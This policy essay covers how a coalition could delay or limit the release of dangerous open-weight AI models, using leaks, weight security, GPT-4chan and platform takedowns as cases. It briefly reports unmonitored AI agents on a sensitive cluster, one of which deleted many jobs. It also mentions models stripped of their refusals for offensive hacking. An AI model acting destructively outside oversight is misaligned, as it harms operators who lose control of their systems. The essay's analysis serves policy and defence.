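A coalition may only need to delay a release, because the danger from it falls once defences are in place. The table shows the minimum payment for a delay, in today's money, for the same developer if its model keeps its value and if competition halves the value of a release each year.

| What the developer agrees to | Payment if the model keeps its value | Payment if the value halves each year |
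|---|---|---|
| Wait six months | $93 million | $650 million |
| Wait three years | $500 million | $1.8 billion |
| Never publish | $2 billion | $2 billion |

Paying a developer to accept a six-month delay costs much less than paying it to accept a permanent ban, but in a fast-moving market a three-year delay costs almost as much as a ban. A ceiling that many developers respect would lower the price of a delay, because the model would keep more of its value while its developer waited.

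The coalition could also let the developer publish on time if the developer removed the dangerous ability. Moonshot tried something like this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the model remained good at hacking, so the coalition should pay only if the removal works. For example, it could pay $100 million if independent evaluators tried to restore the ability by fine-tuning and could not make the model better at hacking than the best existing open model. The developer would keep its publicity and most of its users, so it would probably accept far less than it would want for keeping the model closed.

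This kind of request also fits better with the Chinese government's support for open source. In The Wire China, Loke and Casper propose that American and Chinese experts start with a working group on high-risk open-weight models, advised by leading developers. The group could lead to shared standards and later to agreement on capabilities that neither side would release. Both governments have taken first steps. China's internet regulator urged open-model developers in 2025 to assess security flaws more thoroughly, and America's CAISI tests Chinese models. Loke and Casper warn that either side may be tempted to use safety standards to harm the other's companies. To guard against this, the same tests should decide whether an American company may publish its model and whether a Chinese company gets paid.

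## Plan for releasers who do not respond to costs

Payments and penalties work on developers that weigh them against the benefits of publishing, but they work badly on someone who believes publishing is right whatever the consequences, expects to stay anonymous, or would gain admirers by going to prison.

### Where the deterrence calculation fails

As with companies, a threat deters a release only if p × C exceeds G, where p is the chance of a penalty, C is the harm it would do to the releaser, and G is the gain from releasing. Suppose the penalty is prison and C is 10 for an employee. This figure and the others are invented.

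| Would-be releaser | p | C | p × C | G | Does the threat work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants money | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 2 | Yes |
| Believes models should be public | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 20 | No, as even certain punishment costs only 10 |
| Expects to stay anonymous | 0.05 | 10 | 0.5 | 2 | No, unless C is above 40 |
| Gains standing from punishment | 0.5 | −2 | −1 | 2 | No, and a higher p makes release more attractive |

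In the last row, admiration worth 12 turns a cost of 10 into a net gain of 2. The investigation of PGP's author had some of this effect.

Payments work no better. The believer would need a payment of more than 15 on top of the threat, and may see it as a bribe for silence. A coalition cannot pay someone it cannot identify, and a would-be martyr can win more admiration by publicly refusing the money.

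The believer's G is the easiest of these numbers to change, because it depends on the believer thinking that the release does good. Convincing evidence that a model could help someone make a pandemic virus might reduce G from 20 to below 5, which no realistic penalty could do. A coalition therefore needs to know what believers in openness think.

### What believers in openness argue

The free software movement, which the programmer Richard Stallman started in 1983, holds that people should be free to run, study, change and share the programs they use. Users of a closed model can only run it, on terms the owner can change.

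Others fear concentrated power more. AI Frontiers warns of "digital feudalism", in which workers and small businesses "must rent their digital plows from a handful of companies". It argues that powerful models should be open by default, but accepts restrictions on technology whose only plausible use is unlawful misuse.

A third argument is that secrecy endangers people more than it protects them. *Runaway LLaMA*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, said after the 2023 leak that bad actors would use the leaked model while conscientious researchers respected Meta's copyright. It added that open models such as BLOOM and GPT-NeoX-20B had done much more good than harm "so far", though those models were far weaker than today's.

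People can hold any of these views without leaking a model or breaking the law, and groups that hold them have accepted limits. The volunteers who made BLOOM published it under a licence that forbids certain harmful uses. EleutherAI, which made GPT-NeoX-20B, began in 2020 as an online group that wanted an open equivalent of OpenAI's GPT-3. In 2025 it worked with the UK's AI Security Institute on removing text about biological threats from training data to make open models harder to misuse. One of its founders, Connor Leahy, now campaigns for limits on AI development.

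Nous Research is further from a coalition's position because it trains its Hermes models to follow the user's wishes and refuse as little as possible. But it is a company with investors, so it has something to lose. A coalition that treated all such groups as likely releasers would alienate people who might help it.

Meta's policy on open release has reversed twice in about two years, so a coalition should give more weight to a company's latest releases than to its past statements. Meta once described open-source AI as a way to "control our own destiny", and in 2024 it was the leading American publisher of open models. By August 2025, according to AI Frontiers, it had delayed its largest open model, cited "novel safety concerns" and suggested that it might keep future "superintelligence" models closed. It then signed the open-weights letter in July 2026 and planned in August to publish Muse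 Spark 1.2.

### How LLaMA leaked

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion weights. It granted researchers access case by case, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Approved researchers downloaded the files to their own machines, so any of them could pass the files on.

About a week later, a user called "llamanon" posted a torrent link to the smallest and largest models on the anonymous forum 4chan, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (2023). A torrent splits files into pieces that downloaders pass to one another, so there was no central copy to delete. Somebody also asked Meta to add a torrent link to its GitHub page.

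Meta said some people had tried to get around its approval process, but defended its release strategy. On 20 March a firm acting for Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice about llama-dl, a tool for downloading the weights. GitHub took the tool down, but the torrents kept working. Nobody has publicly identified llamanon, so p was close to zero.

In June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread (US Senate, 2023). They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, a number that affects the risk of a leak. If Meta approved 1,000 people and each had a 0.1 percent chance of sharing the files, the chance that at least one would do so was 63 percent. The senators also asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers use the model on its own servers, which would have avoided this risk.

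Other people improved the model within days. A Google researcher listed the main steps in an internal memo. The memo also leaked, and Patel and Ahmad (2023) published it as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*.

| Date in 2023 | Days after the leak | What appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March | 9 | LLaMA runs on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny cheap computer, but too slowly to be practical |
| 13 March | 10 | Stanford's Alpaca, a version that follows instructions |
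| 18 March | 15 | LLaMA runs at a practical speed on a MacBook |
| 25 March | 22 | GPT4All, trained for $100 |
| 30 March | 27 | Vicuna, trained for $300 |
| 3 April | 31 | Koala, trained for $100, which users liked at least as much as ChatGPT in over half of comparisons |

The memo dates Vicuna to 19 March, but its developers announced it on 30 March. Simon Willison, a programmer, reproduces a chart of GPT-4's grades for three models of the same size. LLaMA scored 68 percent of ChatGPT's mark, Alpaca 76 percent and Vicuna 92 percent. The memo calls this grading method suspect but agrees that Vicuna was clearly better than earlier versions.

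The leak caused only part of this. Stanford's researchers held back Alpaca's trained weights while they talked to Meta, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, but another developer soon published code that let anyone with the leaked files do similar training within hours on one gaming graphics card. The code used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional numbers. People could share those numbers without sharing any of Meta's files, which made Meta's licence even harder to enforce. The memo also mentions that prosecuting individuals is impractical, so p was low for the thousands who used the leaked model as well as for the person who posted it.

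Meta kept to what Zuckerberg called its "open science-based approach" when he spoke to staff after the senators' letter, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*. On 18 July, Meta published a successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download. The leak therefore gave the public a model of this kind about four and a half months early. The senators feared fraud and malware, but by June they could cite only mild uses of LLaMA, such as automated conversations on the dating app Tinder. The case is good evidence of how fast a leaked model spreads, but not of how much harm a leak could do today, because LLaMA was much weaker than current models.

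### How a Mistral model leaked

On about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded the model miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. On one test the model came close to GPT-4, then the strongest model on most tests. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed the leak on an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access.

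Mistral had watermarked the copy so that it could recognise the file later. If each customer gets a different watermark, the developer can trace a leaked copy to the customer who received it, which raises p. But a careful leaker with copies from two customers could compare them and try to remove the marks.

Mensch left a comment suggesting that the poster credit Mistral, and did not ask Hugging Face to take the model down. It was an old model, which Mistral had made by further training Llama 2, so he could be relaxed about the leak. His reply also gave the leaker no chance to become a martyr. A coalition could not respond so lightly to a dangerous model, but it could avoid turning a leaker's trial into a public spectacle. It should not hold the trial in secret, because that would do more damage to civil liberties than most leaks.

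LLaMA and miqu-1-70b both leaked after their developers gave the files to outsiders. A laboratory that keeps its weights on its own servers avoids this risk, leaving theft and leaks by staff as the main dangers.

### Weight security in 2026

The research institute RAND rates the protection of model weights on a scale from 1 to 5. Level 3 should keep out criminal gangs but not skilled government hackers. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that both companies are at or just below level 3. Anthropic disputes the assessments, saying RAND had no access to its internal systems.

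But Anthropic concedes much of this in its August risk report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that document, lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing traffic, two-person approval for access to the weights, and a block on unapproved programs. Anthropic omitted the caveats on six of the ten from the public version, so outsiders can't tell how well those six work.

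It also says its protections are not designed to stop "sophisticated insiders" or government hackers who use new techniques. In an earlier version of its safety policy, it promised protection only against basic insiders, defined as people without even temporary access to the systems that process the weights. The promise therefore did not cover engineers who work with the weights every day, though they could do the most damage.

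Recent incidents show how insiders can get past controls. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that contractors at outside companies had obtained a key that gave them unauthorised access to its models, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Nobody took any weights, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* stresses. In another case, an employee's AI agents were working unmonitored on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and Anthropic found out only because one agent deleted many jobs.

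AI labs are tightening security. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has hired people from the intelligence services to watch for risks among its own staff, and that Meta bars its other employees from the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab. Anthropic has also warned investors that people apply for jobs there under false identities. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers called for tighter limits on what employees can access in October, after an alleged attempt to bug OpenAI.

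### How serious the threat is

People who would release a model on principle rarely have the chips or money to train one. They would need one of these routes:

- **An insider.** Suppose 100 employees can each copy the weights alone, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking them in a given year. The chance of a leak is then 9.5 percent a year. If copying takes two people, the chance that at least two of the 100 are willing is only 0.5 percent. The real figure would be higher, because colleagues influence one another.
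- **A theft.** In 2022 intruders stole the image model of a small company, NovelAI, and the files soon spread by torrent. Leading laboratories are much harder targets, but *Closing the AI Security Gap* says that the best models may now rival some of the most sophisticated hackers. An activist with such a model could be more dangerous than a criminal gang was when RAND designed its scale. A government that stole weights would more likely keep them for itself.
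- **A sympathetic funder.** A billionaire could pay for the chips, but would also have to hire experienced staff and deal with cloud companies. Someone that rich and visible has a lot to lose, so ordinary penalties would often work.
- **A pooled training run.** Volunteers' runs over the internet are still far too small to produce a frontier model.

The insider is the most worrying of these, because one person can release a model that cost billions. In 2027, though, companies that publish regularly are a bigger threat to a limit than any leaker. While open models trail closed ones by about six months, a leak of the best closed model gives the public its abilities roughly six months early. If every developer kept to the limit, a leak could give the public abilities it might otherwise never have had, so weight security matters more the better an agreement works.

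A successful limit also makes stolen weights more valuable. Anthropic expects its own defences to have this effect, because stricter customer checks and measures against distillation make theft a more attractive way to get the same abilities.

### Responses that do not rely on cost

**Protecting the weights** works regardless of what the thief believes. Members could require developers to have two people approve any access to the weights, limit the speed of outgoing connections, and keep as few copies as possible. Customers and researchers would use the model on the developer's servers instead of receiving the files. Most of the public would lose no freedom, but developers would constantly log their employees' activity, and outside researchers could inspect only what the developer allowed. An agreement could guarantee these researchers supervised access to the weights.

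**Screening staff** helps to find spies and people with false identities, but is poor at finding ideologues. Suppose one of 1,000 employees would leak a model. A test that catches 80 percent of leakers and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else would flag about 50 innocent people and have a one-in-five chance of missing the leaker. Many good AI researchers have contributed to open-source projects, so treating such work as a warning sign would punish them for their opinions. Checks by nationality would also be discriminatory. Restricting what each job can access is fairer and more effective.

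**Whistleblowing channels** suit an employee who thinks the company is hiding a danger and would otherwise publish the weights to prove it. California passed a law in 2025 that protects some employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. A coalition could add an independent body with the power to inspect the model. Anonymous reports can harm innocent people, so the accused need a chance to reply. A channel will not satisfy someone who thinks the model belongs to everyone.

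**Limits on large-scale computing** address the funder and, in time, the pooled run. Cloud companies would check who their biggest customers are and report very large training runs. Customers would lose some privacy, and a government could use the reports to watch political opponents or favour its own companies. A threshold near 10²⁶ operations would affect few organisations, but one low enough to catch fine-tuning would reach universities and hobbyists, and enforcing it would mean monitoring home computers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has described the extreme version, a "high-tech panopticon" in which everybody wears a device that watches for dangerous activity. Most harms from open models could not justify so great a loss of freedom.

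**Answering the grievance** reduces the wish to release. Members could allow open release of models below the limit and give universities access to public computing power, as France did when it let BLOOM's developers train on a state supercomputer. They could also promise to publish each withheld model after a fixed period unless independent evaluators still found it dangerous. In the table's example, the believer gained 20 because the model would otherwise have stayed closed. If the coalition will publish it in a year, leaking it earlier might be worth only 4 to the believer. The expected penalty of 5 would then be enough to deter the leak.

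Such a promise has to be credible, and it cannot cover a model that would remain dangerous indefinitely. For those models, the coalition can offer public oversight, with published reasons for each refusal and a right to appeal. Whoever decides which researchers get access could still exclude critics or people from unfriendly countries. Putting open-source developers on the panel that decides would reduce this danger and give people who distrust the laboratories a lawful way to challenge them.

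## Use platforms and professional communities to limit a released model

Most people download models from a few websites, run them on rented computers and pay for services by card. Without a treaty or a new law, the companies behind those services can make a released model harder to find and use, and other researchers can make releasing it less rewarding.

| Measure | Who decides | Speed | What it leaves untouched |
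|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to host a model | The hosting site | Hours to days | Downloaded copies and other hosts |
| Making users request access | The developer or the hosting site | Hours | Copies that approved users pass on |
| Hiding a model from search | The hosting site or a search engine | Hours | Anyone who has the link |
| Withdrawing cloud service | Cloud companies | Days | Users with their own hardware |
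| Withdrawing payment services | Card companies and payment processors | Weeks | Models that people share for free |
| Rejecting papers | Conference committees and journal editors | Months | Releasers who don't need to publish papers |
| Condemning the release publicly | Other researchers | Days to weeks | Releasers who don't care what the critics think |
| Refusing to hire or fund the releaser | Employers, investors and grant-makers | Months to years | Releasers with their own income |

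Most of these measures reduce the reward for releasing a model but leave the model in circulation. A government's refusal to buy the developer's products has the same limitation.

### GPT-4chan

Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, spent about three months on a model he called GPT-4chan. He fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, on three and a half years of posts from /pol/, a 4chan board where many users post racist and misogynist messages. He then ran bots that used the model to post on /pol/ while posing as people. The bots wrote more than 30,000 posts in a few days, half of them within 24 hours. The Gradient (2022) gives the fullest account.

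On 3 June 2022, Kilcher released a video about the experiment and published the weights on Hugging Face, but he did not release the bots' code. The same day, Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher, objected that anyone could download a model made to produce harmful text.

Hugging Face at first kept the model but disabled the box that let visitors try it on the site. In KCramer's thread *Decision to Post* on the model's page, the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the bot experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate". But he thought researchers could learn from the model, and said Kilcher had warned users clearly about its problems. He also cited the model's higher score than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. This was a weak reason because both models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version, so the higher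 score may only mean that GPT-4chan's answers were more random.

Critics in the thread pointed out that people had already downloaded the model more than a thousand times. According to Fortune (2022), Delangue announced on 7 June that his staff had rushed out a first version of a gate, which makes users request access. Hugging Face soon disabled access completely, but by then the model had more than 1,400 downloads. Kilcher had contacted the company before publishing, when the gate was not ready. One of its engineers later said the company should probably have asked him to wait.

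The restriction probably came a few hours too late. The Internet Archive's entry for its copy of the model, Kilcher's *GPT-4chan Model* (2022), is timestamped 01:56 on 7 June, and Delangue's team in Paris added the restriction after waking up that day. Years later, the *GPT-4chan* page in the documentation for text-generation-webui, a popular program for running models at home, still listed a torrent and a direct download.

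If each downloader has only a 0.1 percent chance of posting the model elsewhere, a host must act within about 105 downloads to keep the chance of a new copy below 10 percent. After 1,400 downloads, that chance is 75 percent.

On 21 June the Stanford professors Percy Liang and Rob Reich circulated a statement condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan. It had 360 signatories by 5 July, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and staff of Google, DeepMind and OpenAI. Liang and Reich accepted that there can be good reasons to train a model on toxic speech, for example to detect it. They objected to Kilcher's deceptive use of the bots, which he had called a prank, and wrote that the field lacked norms for such cases.

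According to Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?*, Dustin Tran of Google Brain also opposed the unrestricted deployment, but he thought a letter against one independent researcher "smells of unnecessary pitchfork behaviour". Others defended the model as useful for combating hate speech. Kilcher asked his critics for one concrete harm that existing models could not have caused. Andrey Kurenkov replied in The Gradient that this was like publishing a malware toolkit and calling it safe because nobody had used it within a few days. Kurenkov was right that a few days proves little, but anyone could have fine-tuned GPT-J on the same public posts, as Kilcher pointed out.

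The statement came two weeks after Hugging Face had restricted the model, so it could only influence later releases. Slight evidence suggests that either the statement or the removal did influence them. The developer who later released two models trained on 4chan posts wrote in *GPT4chan Series Release* that nobody had made a serious one for a long time, and left /pol/ out of the training data. The larger of the two models was still on Hugging Face about a year after its upload, according to v2ray's page for *GPT4chan-24B*.

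### Payment companies and Civitai

Civitai is a site for sharing models that generate images and video. Many of its models reproduced the faces of real people, mostly famous women, and users used these models to make pornography of the women without their consent. In December 2023 the cloud company OctoML, which had generated images for Civitai, dropped it days after press reports about possible child sexual abuse material, according to Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider*, but Civitai stayed online.

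Payment companies had more effect in 2025. Under pressure from them, Civitai first banned depictions of incest and self-harm. It also made content showing real people harder to find and stopped users earning money from it (404 Media, *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*). Its card processor still cut it off, with card payments due to stop on 23 May (404 Media, *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*). That month Civitai banned models of real people altogether, citing payment pressure and new American and European laws (404 Media, *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*). It deleted at least 50,000 models. Tensor.Art, a similar site, soon restricted pornographic and celebrity models, also because of payment pressure (404 Media, *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*).

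404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that by July users had moved more than 5,000 of the deleted models to Hugging Face. They gave the copies names such as "Test model" and built a separate website where people could look up a deleted model and find its new address. About a tenth of the models came back on one site within two months, and more may have reappeared elsewhere. But someone who searched Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not have found them, so the ban probably reduced casual use.

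The lookup site accepted hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. A host can use hashes to block exact copies automatically, but changing a single weight gives the file a new hash.

Civitai was vulnerable to pressure from card companies because it sold memberships and a currency for generating images. A developer who gives weights away takes no payments for the download that card companies could block. They could instead threaten to stop processing payments for the site that hosts the weights or for the developer's paid online service, but a Chinese developer can take payments in China without them.

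### What Hugging Face removes now

Hugging Face's rules forbid models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Yet *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". These are about 0.2 percent of the more than 3 million models on the site, and many are probably too weak to matter to a coalition.

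In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for offensive hacking. It left similar models up, including others by the same uploader, and did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it treated them differently.

Removing a model's refusals does not prove criminal intent. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a tool for doing so, says it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". But if hosts decide whether to take down a model based on the uploader's description, the same weights can stay online under a milder one. A coalition should instead ask hosts to judge a model by what it can do once its refusals are removed. Under that test, hosts might also have to take down the original GLM-5.3.

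Hugging Face has much more control over its Spaces, which are apps that people use in a browser without downloading any weights. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) reports that seven of the nine top-ranked image-editing Spaces would undress a woman in a picture, and that only 3 percent of the Spaces it audited showed signs of checking their output. In a letter from the Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Maggie Hassan asked the company to explain its safeguards and noted that it had reportedly called platform-wide filtering technically impossible.

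On 5 August AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can make such images. Testing an app is easier than filtering every request, so the prototype does not refute the company, but it suggests that Hugging Face could find and remove the worst apps. A host could test the hacking ability of the models behind its apps in a similar way.

### Other hosts and torrents

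A developer that Hugging Face turns away can publish elsewhere. Chinese users need a virtual private network to reach the site, as L-Squared wrote in *Hugging Face Blocked! “Self-Castrating” China’s ML Development + Jordan at APEC*, and many use Alibaba's ModelScope instead. Alibaba publishes open models itself, so it has little reason to refuse a model because an American host did, although Beijing could order it to. A policy that covered only Western hosts would therefore leave the same files available on another large public site.

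People can share a model by torrent without a hosting site, as they did when LLaMA leaked, though large models are somewhat harder to share this way. Over a home connection of 100 megabits per second, the smaller version of GPT-4chan takes about 16 minutes to download, while Kimi K3 takes about 35 hours. A criminal group can wait that long, but few volunteers will keep storing and sharing a file that large, so an unpopular frontier model might disappear from torrent networks. People would keep sharing a popular one.

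Sites that host models can do the most about harms that come from many casual users. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) finds that a few models produce a disproportionate share of the sexual AI videos online, and that people get variants of these models largely from a few sites. If those sites removed the variants, many users would probably give up. Removal does much less to stop a group planning a pandemic, because the group needs only one copy of a model and has good reason to look for it.

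For very large models, the cloud companies that run them for customers may matter more in limiting misuse than the sites that store the weights, because few attackers own hardware that can run such models. Cloud companies have no such influence over a small model that runs on a laptop.

These measures can also reduce what a developer earns from a release. Suppose a release is worth $1 billion to a developer, including $300 million from foreign customers and recruits who would discover the model through Western platforms. If the platforms credibly promise in advance to refuse the model, the release is worth only $700 million. A penalty with a 30 percent chance of being imposed would then have to be about $2.3 billion to deter the developer, instead of $3.3 billion.

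### When lost prestige deters

Condemnation works best on people whose careers depend on the critics. In 2025 researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to argue with people on Reddit, an experiment much like Kilcher's. After an outcry they decided not to publish their results, and the university warned the lead researcher. Academics need publications to get grants and jobs. But the outcry came after the bots had posted, too late to prevent the experiment.

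Kilcher had less to lose because he was chief technology officer of a company, had his own audience, and had already dropped his plan for an academic paper. His followers mostly liked the video, which soon became the fifth most watched on his channel with 143,000 views. It earned him no advertising money, but the controversy brought attention. Oakden-Rayner received a wave of transphobic abuse, which Kilcher condemned. Critics who expect similar abuse may not speak up about future releases.

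A firm is most sensitive to the opinion of people it wants to hire. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Other companies took over the work. A developer that recruits mainly in China and whose government celebrates its releases would feel much less pressure from an American petition, and might even use the petition as publicity.

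Researchers who want to discourage a release without promoting it could first write to the developer privately. If that fails, they can criticise the decision publicly without naming or linking to the files. Conferences could announce in advance that they will not accept papers whose authors published a model above an agreed limit, which is fairer than making a rule in response to one person's release. Such a rule would have little effect on companies that announce models in blog posts.

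### Who should decide

The hosting sites have a stake in whether released models stay available. Nvidia agreed in September to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, and Huang (2026) promised in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the site would continue to support open-weight models from every developer. Nvidia, which profits from wide use of models, backed the July open-weights letter, as did Microsoft, which owns GitHub. These interests make the sites unlikely to remove useful models out of excessive caution, but also make them poor judges of when a popular model is too dangerous to host.

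Hosts can also be inconsistent. Hugging Face took down models that made Xi Jinping sing but kept similar ones of Joe Biden, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*. A co-founder justified one removal by saying that use for "political purposes" broke the terms of some underlying software. China was blocking the site at the time, which is reason to suspect, but not proof, that the company was trying to please Beijing.

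Payment companies are worse placed to decide what should be removed. They know little about model capabilities, and they cut off customers mainly to protect their own business. Their pressure on Civitai reduced a serious abuse, but they could use the same power to force the removal of lawful material that embarrasses a bank. Governments can offer hearings and appeals, but some would use removal powers against their critics.

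It would be better for independent evaluators to test whether a model exceeds the limit, and for hosts to agree beforehand to act on the result. Hosts could hold uploads above a certain size for a few days before anyone can download them, which would affect few developers and avoid the race that Hugging Face lost in 2022. If a dangerous model appeared anyway, the host would immediately require users to request access, publish the reasons and allow an appeal within, say, two weeks. Neither Nvidia nor any other host should fund the evaluators, because they would also have to judge models that those companies publish themselves.
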